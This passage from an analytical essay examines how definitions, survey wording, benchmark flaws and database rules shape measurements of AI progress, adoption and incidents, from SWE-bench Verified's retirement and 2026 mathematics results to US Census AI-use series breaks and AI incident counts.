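| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition does well on the first question because it left room for later models to pass when it was published. It also builds in the transfer question, since a model can't make up for a missing ability by excelling at another. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that this one doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it or must act on its own initiative.

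An intelligent person can fall short of this definition. A man who could no longer form new memories after a brain injury would score close to zero for storing them, so his total would be below 100. His friends would still call him intelligent, though he would struggle to hold most jobs. Requiring a perfect score is therefore too strict as a test of intelligence, but more reasonable as a test of whether a machine could replace a well-educated adult. The definition would be easier to judge if the table also showed how a sample of such adults scored.

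### Why researchers retired SWE-bench Verified

Researchers also stop using tests for reasons unrelated to the AI effect. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard measure of AI programming. It has 500 problems based on bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report or request and the code, then writes a change without seeing the tests that will grade it. The change has to pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking anything that worked before.

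OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. This looked like saturation, where scores bunch near the top and no longer show which models are better. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test.

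Experienced engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests were too narrow. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests were too broad and checked for features that nobody had requested. A skilled human programmer would also have failed many of these problems.

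The audit also gives a rough ceiling for honest scores. About 82 of the 138 audited problems were faulty, and these make up 16.4 percent of the full set of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 percent. The best published score was already within three points of that. The ceiling might be lower, because the engineers didn't audit the problems o3 could solve, or somewhat higher, because a lucky guess can satisfy a faulty test.

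The other fault was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test material. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with hints about particular problems, each could reproduce details of the problem or the original programmer's solution, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

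Faulty grading makes models look worse than they are, while contamination makes them look better, so a score of 80 percent could be too low for one model and too high for another. OpenAI sells programming models and has an interest in how people measure them, but its evidence counted against its own model as well as its competitors'. It did not say that fixing software takes no intelligence, and it recommended a similar test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. Someone who saw only that a famous benchmark had disappeared might mistake the change for goalpost-moving.

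### Mathematics in 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid much of this trouble. No model can memorise a proof that nobody has written, and a program such as Lean, which checks every logical step, can do much of the grading. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Olympiad problems have known answers, so this left room to doubt that AI could do research. In February 2026, mathematicians ran First Proof, a set of research questions chosen because their answers were unlikely to be in training data, and models solved more than half. In a second round in June, the best model got six or seven of ten right, which Howlett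 (2026) reported under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Far larger results followed. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them proved that the Riemann zeta function, which controls how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, states that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a machine had verified the proof.

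One way to discount AI's mathematical results is to say that models mainly find counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, and a fast machine can test a great many candidates. In August, Gowers (2026) considered this idea in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* and stressed that models could also prove difficult theorems. But he observed that nearly all the most famous problems they had solved by then were settled by counterexamples.

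Gowers also showed that counterexamples are surprisingly hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number beyond some point N is the sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the claim that for every N, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov's N is therefore a counterexample to a general claim, but no mathematician would describe his theorem that way. Gowers suggests looking at which part of the statement the mathematician had to work on. Vinogradov worked to show that any large odd number is a sum of three primes, and N followed from that proof.

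*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21 percent. A different definition of "counterexample" would change this number, but it would have to reclassify 108 of the other 294 results to bring counterexamples to even half of the total.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best test of the idea. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The comparison matters because a high share for AI would mean little if human mathematicians had the same share. It gives no support to the view that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. The AI figure agrees with Leech's, but the two samples probably overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation.

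Ranking problems by mentions also prevents an AI company from choosing which problems count after seeing its results. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Frequently mentioned problems are not always hard, and some of the 32 involved people working closely with AI, but neither fact comes close to explaining the increase.

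Gowers's observation was not goalpost-moving, because he dated it, said he expected models to change quickly and stated it clearly enough to be checked. It described the famous results up to August fairly well, but not the larger set that came after.

Another objection to the results is that AI only recombines known methods. Quattrociocchi and colleagues said this before the autumn's results, about models' solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cited Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, and added that some Erdős problems stayed open because few people had tried them. The second point was fair for obscure problems but can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. The first is a weaker objection if people do the same. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a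 few tricks that they reuse. OpenAI's model had used one of Sauer's own tricks to solve two very different problems, and he called the solutions deeply creative.

*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) describes a conversation within a week of the Riemann proof, in which a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI can't be truly creative because it has never come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that AI can't meet this standard yet, almost by definition, since a question takes years to become that famous and models have done independent research for less than a year. Nearly all human mathematicians would fail it too. This is a clear case of goalpost-moving, although Häggström is reporting a conversation with someone he disagrees with.

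De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say a proof should be something people can understand and share. They didn't invent this standard to exclude machines. The mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, said the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis quoted him in *The fall of the theorem economy* in April 2026, before the Riemann proof. Mathematicians have also applied the standard to one another's work. In 1976, many complained when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer check too long for anyone to follow.

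De Toffoli and Duede's standard passes the first and third questions, but it is a standard for what mathematicians should want from a proof. A proof that nobody understands is still evidence that the system that found it can solve very hard problems. Aaronson (2026) treats usefulness similarly in *The Mathocalypse*. He knows of no direct practical use for the October results but thinks anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses. He expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas. That is a good reason for De Toffoli and Duede to want intelligible proofs, but it doesn't make the existing ones empty.

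### Yardsticks that stay fixed

Researchers could avoid much of this argument by measuring the same thing every year without using the word "intelligence". *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests a crude way to do this in mathematics, by counting solutions to problems on existing lists, such as David Hilbert's from 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems of 2000. Both lists were made before today's language models, so the problems could not have been chosen to make those models look good or bad.

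Even such a count depends on accurate records. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online list of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved". But mathematicians had solved some of them years before the website recorded the solutions. Lists also run out of usable problems, because a solved problem can't test the next model, and the problems that remain may be harder or merely neglected.

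For everyday software work, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For a task that takes people t minutes, the fitted curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

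where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and k is 0.6. It should then complete about 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. In 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nobody has to agree on whether a model is intelligent, or even call it AI, to check that figure.

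The method measures tasks by how long skilled people take to do them, so it cannot rate a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no one has found in more than 150 years. The horizon also becomes uncertain when a model completes nearly all the tasks, and few of METR's 2025 tasks took people longer than a working day. Most had clear instructions and results that a program could score, so a model may do worse in an office where nobody has written down what the customer wants. The horizon is also based on a 50% chance of success, which is too low for work that must be right every time.

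Linked scales deal with tests that wear out. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where s shows how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The models that took several benchmarks connect the rest. Here is an invented example with s set to 1. A model with a capability of 2 scores 88 percent on an old test of difficulty 0 and 27 percent on a new test of difficulty 3. An earlier model took only the old test and scored 27 percent, which puts its capability at −1. A later model took only the new test and scored 73 percent, which puts it at 4. The scale places these two models 5 units apart although they never took the same test.

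If contamination had inflated the middle model's score on the old test, that test would look too easy and the scale would give the wrong distance between the other two models. A linked scale can therefore retain the faults of a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified after everyone has stopped using it. A five-unit gain on the scale also doesn't show which jobs a model can now do, and if most of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, improving at nursing advice will hardly raise a model's score.

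A test can also hide progress when its standard stays fixed, if its scale stops too low. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics on Hendrycks's scale in 2025, because that scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. Harder mathematics, from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis, therefore adds nothing to the total. Someone who followed only that score would miss the most dramatic progress of 2026.

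### Forecasts that depend on a disputed word

Arguments over standards often continue as arguments over detailed rules, even though forecasters have to decide in advance what will count. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview every candidate for two hours. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats can fairly be described as passing the Turing test, but it doesn't settle the bet. The stricter rules can't be goalpost-moving, since both men agreed to them more than twenty years earlier.

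Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when the first "weakly general AI" will be announced. The question defines that vague phrase by four tasks that a single system must complete, including a mathematics exam and an old video game. But another task is to pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest last held in 2019. Whoever resolves the question has to judge what would have won a prize that no longer exists. An early or late resolution date could then reflect that judgment as much as the technology.

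Gary Marcus, one of the critics in the *Nature* exchange, has put his own standard in writing. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, so a computer can do most of the judging. Another is to write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays, which a panel would have to judge by taste, and its judgment could decide the bet if the count ends at seven or eight.

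A small change of wording can decide whether a forecast can be resolved, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve it. He picked AI, and added that he believed AI would be involved if anything happened soon. His second statement came true, but the original question has no clear answer because Alpöge guided the approach and Claude did much of the work. It would have been better to ask by what date Lean would accept a proof and, separately, how much of that proof a model had written.

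## How much of the measured growth in AI comes from wording?

In the autumn of 2025, the share of US businesses that reported using AI rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent in roughly two months, nearly all because the survey question changed. The figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Since it began asking about AI in September 2023, the survey has had two series breaks, which are changes of question or definition that make earlier and later figures incomparable.

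### What changed in November 2025

The Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". Both versions gave the same examples of AI: machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. The change therefore affected which uses of AI count, not which systems count as AI. A bakery that considered its chatbot AI but used it only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

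The Census Bureau had chosen the narrow wording to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. But many respondents may not have known what counted as production. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company doesn't make goods as a factory does, and that the question missed heavy use of AI in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp sells corporate payment cards and publishes its own AI adoption figures, which in a sense compete with the survey's. But it reports that the Bureau gave much the same reasons for the change.

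The Bureau had already planned interviews to test broader questions for a supplement, a longer set of questions about AI that it adds to the survey for a few months. In this kind of interview, called cognitive testing, people go through a draft questionnaire while researchers look for places where they misunderstand it. The Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) lists the interviewers' goals, which included finding out whether people could answer as intended and how to fix any questions that caused problems. Such interviews involve too few people to predict how much a new wording will change the national figure.

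The Bureau sent out the new main question and the supplement on 17 November 2025, and started a new series with the answers instead of adjusting the old figures. Kent Applied, a health-care consultant, reproduces the data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In that copy, the new series begins at 17.3 percent and reaches 24.6 percent for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. The wording then changed a second time, and the latest figure is 25.0 percent, for the two weeks ending 1 November.

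### How joining the two series invents growth

If the two series are joined, AI use appears to rise from 10 percent in September 2025 to 24.6 percent in October 2026, a gain of 14.6 percentage points. Half of that gain, 7.3 points, was measured using the new question alone. The other half appears at the switch from the old question to the new one.

A little of the jump at the break was probably real growth, because about two months passed between the last old figure and the first new one. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that use under the old question had grown by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month. Two more months at that pace would add about 0.7 points, leaving 6.6 points, or 45 percent of the total rise, due to the wording.

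The error is larger over the full period. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the first figure, from September 2023, as 3.7 percent.

| Comparison | First figure | Last figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question, September 2023 to September 2025 | 3.7% | 10% | 2.7 times |
| New question, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 1.4 times |
| Both series joined as they stand | 3.7% | 24.6% | 6.6 times |
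| Both series linked by multiplying their growth | – | – | 3.8 times |

The last row removes the jump by multiplying 2.7 by 1.4. This common repair assumes that use in any function and use in production grow at the same rate, which the industry figures give reason to doubt. Allen found that the new question raised reported use by 47 percent in professional services, such as law and consulting, and by 159 percent in manufacturing. Joining the series without adjustment would make it look as though manufacturers had more than doubled their use of AI in two months. If the ratio between the two measures differs this much between industries, it may well change over time too.

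Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated a chart from September 2025 in which AI use among companies with at least 250 employees seemed to be slowing, at about 12 percent. Under the new question, the figure was about 30 percent by February 2026 and 40 percent by October. Joining the two series would make an apparent slowdown look like a threefold rise, so Willison's chart leaves a gap between them to keep readers from mistaking one for the other. The rise from 30 to 40 percent is real growth in reported use, since both figures come from the new question.

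The Bureau could have avoided the problem by sending the old wording to a randomly chosen half of the businesses and the new wording to the other half for a while. It received about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025. With 10,000 answers to each version, the margin of error on a difference between 10 and 17 percent is about one percentage point, or somewhat more after weighting, so a single two-week survey would have been enough to measure a seven-point jump. The real growth between September and November would not have affected the result, because both halves would have answered at the same time.

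Since November 2025, the main question has measured only the total share of businesses using AI in any function. That total combines businesses that use AI in production with those that use it only for other things, so the rise to 24.6 percent could come from factories that put AI on the production line, from offices that use it for marketing, or from both. Keeping both the production question and the any-function question for a year would have shown more about the source of the rise.

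### What naming the technologies may add

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey that asks about AI differently. It shows firms in 32 countries a list of eight technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition and image recognition, and asks whether they use any of them for any business purpose. It also asks what they use them for, so the share of firms using AI in production can be compared with the share using it for any purpose, among the same firms at the same time.

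The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) used these answers to estimate what the old US question had missed. The post, from a regional branch of the US central bank, draws on a longer paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), *Mind the Gap*. Its starting point is that surveys of workers suggested 35 to 40 percent of Americans used AI at work, a larger share than in Europe, but surveys of firms seemed to put the United States behind Europe.

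The projection takes three steps:

1. Only about 21 percent of the European firms that use AI use it in production. More of them use it for marketing and sales (35 percent) or for organising the business (31 percent).
2. The share of firms using AI for any purpose is therefore about 1 / 0.21, or 4.8, times the share using it in production.
3. In early 2025, about 7 percent of US firms used AI in production. Multiplying by 4.8 gives 33 percent. The economists used the relationship across countries instead of this simple ratio and got 34 percent.

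The projected rate of 34 percent would put the United States about level with the Netherlands and among the leading countries in Europe. The new US question, asked a few months later, produced a rate of 17 percent. By then production use had grown to 10 percent, for which the same European relationship predicts 45.4 percent, so the updated projection was about 28 points too high.

The St. Louis Fed economists think much of the gap may come from the list. A manager whose firm transcribes its phone calls may not think of this as AI when asked a general question, but will tick "speech recognition" on a list. In the labelled-count formula, naming the technologies raises s, the share of real AI systems that people recognise as AI. In Gallup's survey, many people who had used products containing AI said they hadn't used AI, which suggests this effect can be large for consumers.

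The economists also point out that the Census Bureau's two supplements, one covering more technologies and the other more business functions, both found higher rates of AI use than the main question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that in the second supplement, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23 percent of firms. More detailed questions do produce higher rates, but this five-point difference is much smaller than 28 points.

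Other differences between the surveys could explain part of the gap. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the economists found that leaving them out of the US figures makes little difference. About 10 or 11 percent of US respondents in late 2025 said they did not know whether their business used AI. Counting all of their businesses as AI users would have raised the US rate to only about 28 percent. The US question also covers just the last two weeks, so it can miss a firm that uses AI once a month.

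The multiplier may be wrong for the United States. The old US question was about producing "goods or services", so an American accountant who used AI on a client's books could reasonably have said yes. A European accountant might have ticked accounting instead of production for the same work. If Americans understood production more broadly, the old question missed less AI use than the projection implies. The small jump in professional services, where the product is a service, supports this explanation.

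The 28 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the list's effect than an estimate of it. To isolate that effect, the Census Bureau could show the eight technologies to a random half of its US sample and ask the rest the general question.

### When the name changed

The second break involved a change of name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gives SI the definition that AI already has in US law (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). From 19 October the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explained in brackets that this was formerly called AI.

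This looks like a rare chance to see how a new name affects a count while the technology stays the same. Reported use was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the first two with the new one. The fall of 0.4 points is not unusual, since changes from one survey to the next in the previous eleven months ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 1.1. But the figure had been rising by about half a point per survey since July, so the new wording may have lowered it slightly.

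International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of "do not know" answers has risen to 13.9 percent since the change, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. It may have, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). A shop owner who knows the word in that sense could honestly say that her business doesn't use it.

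The Bureau also changed the examples, from mostly techniques, such as machine learning, to mostly uses, such as marketing, forecasting and setting prices. The new examples could remind respondents of uses they would otherwise have forgotten, and so hide a drop in "yes" answers caused by the name. The stable total makes a large net effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the name.

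### Firms, workers and payments

Some of the widest gaps between AI statistics have little to do with wording. These four figures all describe the United States around the end of 2025:

| What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in any function | 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers employed by firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% |

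The first two rows use the same answers, but weighting them by employees nearly doubles the figure because large firms use AI more. About 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce. Allen considers such differences in who is counted the main reason the surveys disagree. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency, which could raise this last figure.

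The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports, from Ramp's data, that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. Payment records show whether a firm paid a supplier, so nobody has to ask a manager what AI is, but someone still has to decide which suppliers sell AI. The count misses free chatbots and AI features inside ordinary office software, and Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses.

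Answers to a survey question can change over time even if its wording stays the same. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, warns that respondents' understanding of AI may change as the technology spreads. Some of the growth under the new Census question could come from managers who now count software they already had, while others may have stopped counting older systems. The break doesn't affect the 7.3-point rise since November 2025, but changes in how respondents interpret the term "AI" could still affect it, and nobody has measured by how much.

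### Papers, patents and job advertisements

Researchers who count AI papers, patents or job advertisements have to decide which documents are about AI. The simplest method is to search for keywords such as "neural network". This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but the count depends on which words the writers chose. If engineers who used to write "pattern recognition" now write "machine learning" for the same method, a search for "machine learning" will find more documents even if use of the method hasn't grown.

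The alternative is a trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell AI documents from others. It can recognise a relevant document that uses none of the expected words. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020), Dunham, Melot and Murdick trained one on papers from an online archive where authors choose subject tags for their own work. Of the papers it marked as AI, 83 percent were (its precision), and it found 85 percent of all the AI papers (its recall). The number of papers such a program marks is

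papers marked = true number of AI papers × recall / precision

If a classifier finds 85 percent of AI papers, and 83 percent of the papers it marks are really about AI, it will mark about 1,024 papers for every 1,000 AI papers. The total is almost right because the wrongly included papers make up for the missed ones. The trend is right only if both rates stay the same from year to year. If the classifier found only 60 percent of the AI papers from an earlier decade, with the same precision, it would mark 723 for every 1,000, and the ratio of recent to earlier papers would look 42 percent larger than it was. The classifier also depends on how people use the word AI, since it learns from tags that authors chose according to their own idea of the field.

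The measured trend in AI patents has varied with the method used to identify them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods to US patents from 1990 to 2019: a keyword search, a search for citations of AI research, a method from the World Intellectual Property Organization, and the US patent office's trained classifier. The share of patents identified as AI ranged from 3 to 17 percent. The keyword search found the fewest AI patents but showed the strongest growth. The patent office's classifier found the most, and its patents showed the weakest signs of a fast-growing technology with uses in many fields.

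Changing vocabulary is one likely reason for the difference. Searches for terms that became popular in the 2010s find recent patents but miss older ones that described similar work in other words. But the classifier also covers a wider range of techniques, some of which may have grown more slowly. To find out which trend is more accurate, experts would need to read a sample of patents from each period, including some that no method had marked.

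Job advertisements that ask for AI skills can also be for people who will build AI systems or for people who will only use them. The same search may match an advertisement for an engineer who trains language models and one for a marketing manager who knows ChatGPT. The number of matches can therefore rise because AI tools are spreading, even if no more people are developing AI.

A keyword list from 2015 doesn't include "large language model", so it misses new jobs advertised with that term, but a list that researchers update every year can show growth simply because it has got longer. Li's study of corporate talk about AI avoided this by keeping to 100 terms a year, though new terms may still be broader or more common than the ones they replace. A safer approach is to run both the old and new lists on the same year's advertisements and report the difference.

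### Layoffs attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts by the reasons employers give, including AI. The number attributed to AI can rise because AI is replacing more workers or because more employers choose to cite AI instead of falling sales. Knowing whether AI caused a layoff requires knowing whether the company would have kept those workers without it.

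The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.6 percent said AI had reduced it, and two years later 2.0 percent did. Both times, slightly more said AI had increased it. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on employment at their firms over the previous three years, although they expected AI to cut it by 0.7 percent over the next three.

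These answers don't rule out AI as a cause of the announced layoffs. The Census figures count businesses, not jobs, so a few very large employers could cut many thousands of jobs without noticeably changing a figure like 2 percent. The figures also rely on managers' own assessments, which Goldschlag expects to become less reliable the longer firms use AI, because managers will find it harder to separate its effects from those of other changes made at the same time.

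## What do counts of AI incidents measure?

Two public databases collect news reports of harm involving AI. Around the middle of 2026, one listed 1,460 incidents and the other 9,218. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm, but the databases differ on the details and find incidents in different ways. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report both totals in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and warn against using such counts to measure how dangerous AI is.

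The smaller total comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project. The larger comes from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A third collection, the AIAAIC repository, deliberately covers more than AI. Its name stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies".

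### How an event gets into a database

| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | News articles, with some court filings, research papers and social media posts | News articles from one monitoring service | General and trade news |
| How events arrive | Anyone can submit a report | Software collects them daily | Anyone can submit a report |
| Who or what decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
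| Software that may not be AI | Included if it does work commonly associated with human intelligence | Included if it meets the OECD's definition of an AI system and the event carries an AI tag | Included, because algorithms and automation are in scope |

The OECD monitor depends most directly on the word AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes only events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition. A small language model then discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify the individual articles, and the most common classification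 among an event's articles can replace the event's original one. If journalists describe a harmful program only as "the bank's software", Event Registry may not tag the event, in which case it never reaches the language models.

The AIID depends on what a small number of people read. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors who described their methods come across an article about an incident and send it in, though some also run keyword searches. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) add that a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters have sent only one. A new editor with an interest in hospitals could therefore increase the number of medical incidents recorded.

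AIAAIC's wider scope makes it less likely to miss a harmful algorithm that nobody calls AI, but it also includes disputes that other databases might leave out. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) looked at six of its entries from 2024 and thought three might not be AI incidents, depending on the definition. Two concerned companies that trained models on other people's images or videos. In the third, scientific journals had published papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene blamed on the papers' authors and the journals' screening. In May 2024 AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and the AIID 657, but their rules for inclusion are so different that the larger number doesn't show that AIAAIC had found more harm.

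### Why the OECD has six times as many incidents

Software that continuously scans the news will find more events than volunteers will, but it also counts some events more than once. The OECD adds new articles to an event for only four days, and it acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a driverless car kills someone in March, the family sues in June and the company settles the following year, the OECD's monitor may record three incidents. AIID editors would attach all the articles to a single incident.

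The monitor also picks up articles about trends that describe no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues found both problems when they searched for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged users in the United States to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. The search returned 77 entries in the OECD monitor and 12 in the AIID. After they removed duplicates and general stories, only three individual cases remained from the OECD monitor. The AIID entries included six, though that count also covered suicidal thoughts.

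A much larger clean-up had a similar result. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three databases, combined records of the same event, and dropped OECD entries that described no actual harm or no AI system. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed a few months earlier. The OECD was the only source for 6,129 of the 9,001, so its news search does find many incidents that volunteers miss.

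The OECD's figures may also contain a series break. In November 2024 the OECD began using language models to classify events, and it has been reclassifying older events the same way, so a chart that mixes the two methods could show a jump caused only by the change in method. The current rate is also uncertain, because the OECD's description gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

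Incidents also vary in scale. An AIID record may describe a single death or a company's estimate covering thousands of users. The AIID counts near harms as incidents, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

### What the AIID accepts as AI

The editors of the AI Incident Database have never had a precise test for what counts as AI. In *Defining an “AI Incident”*, they explain that computer scientists and philosophers have long debated the definition, so the editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. The database describes its first thousand or so reports as "intentionally broad", and its examples include a trading algorithm that caused a sudden market crash.

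The current rules are in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version dates from 1 October. The guide defines AI as any machine ability that people usually associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, classification, reasoning or the use of language. This definition depends on the task a program performs, not on whether the program learned from data or follows rules that people wrote, so a simple formula that predicts which borrowers will default could qualify.

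The guide's definition uses the phrase "commonly associated with human intelligence", so it could narrow over time through the AI effect, as people stop associating a task with intelligence once machines do it routinely. The list of examples limits this narrowing, because prediction stays on the list however ordinary it becomes.

Editors decide whether AI is implicated in a harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. For example, if a lawyer files a brief containing court cases that a chatbot invented, AI is implicated even though the lawyer should have checked them, because the cases would not have been in the brief without the chatbot.

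Atherton and McGregor also tell editors not to record an AI incident just because an organisation calls a program "AI". In one of their examples, a company's AI program exposes employees' data because of ordinary faults in its login controls. No AI component caused the leak, so it is out of scope. They are equally wary of "agent" and "agentic" as marketing labels, and want evidence of what the system did. The case of the shopping app Nate would probably be out of scope too. Its founder allegedly told investors that AI was completing purchases when people in a call centre were doing it, so the investors' losses came from a claim about AI rather than from anything an AI system did.

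These rules guard well against AI washing, because they stop a false AI label from adding to the count. They do much less about harms that nobody labels as AI, because editors can assess only what people send them. They also don't fix one definition for every record, because the guide applies to new records and those under active revision, while older ones may reflect earlier practice until someone reviews them.

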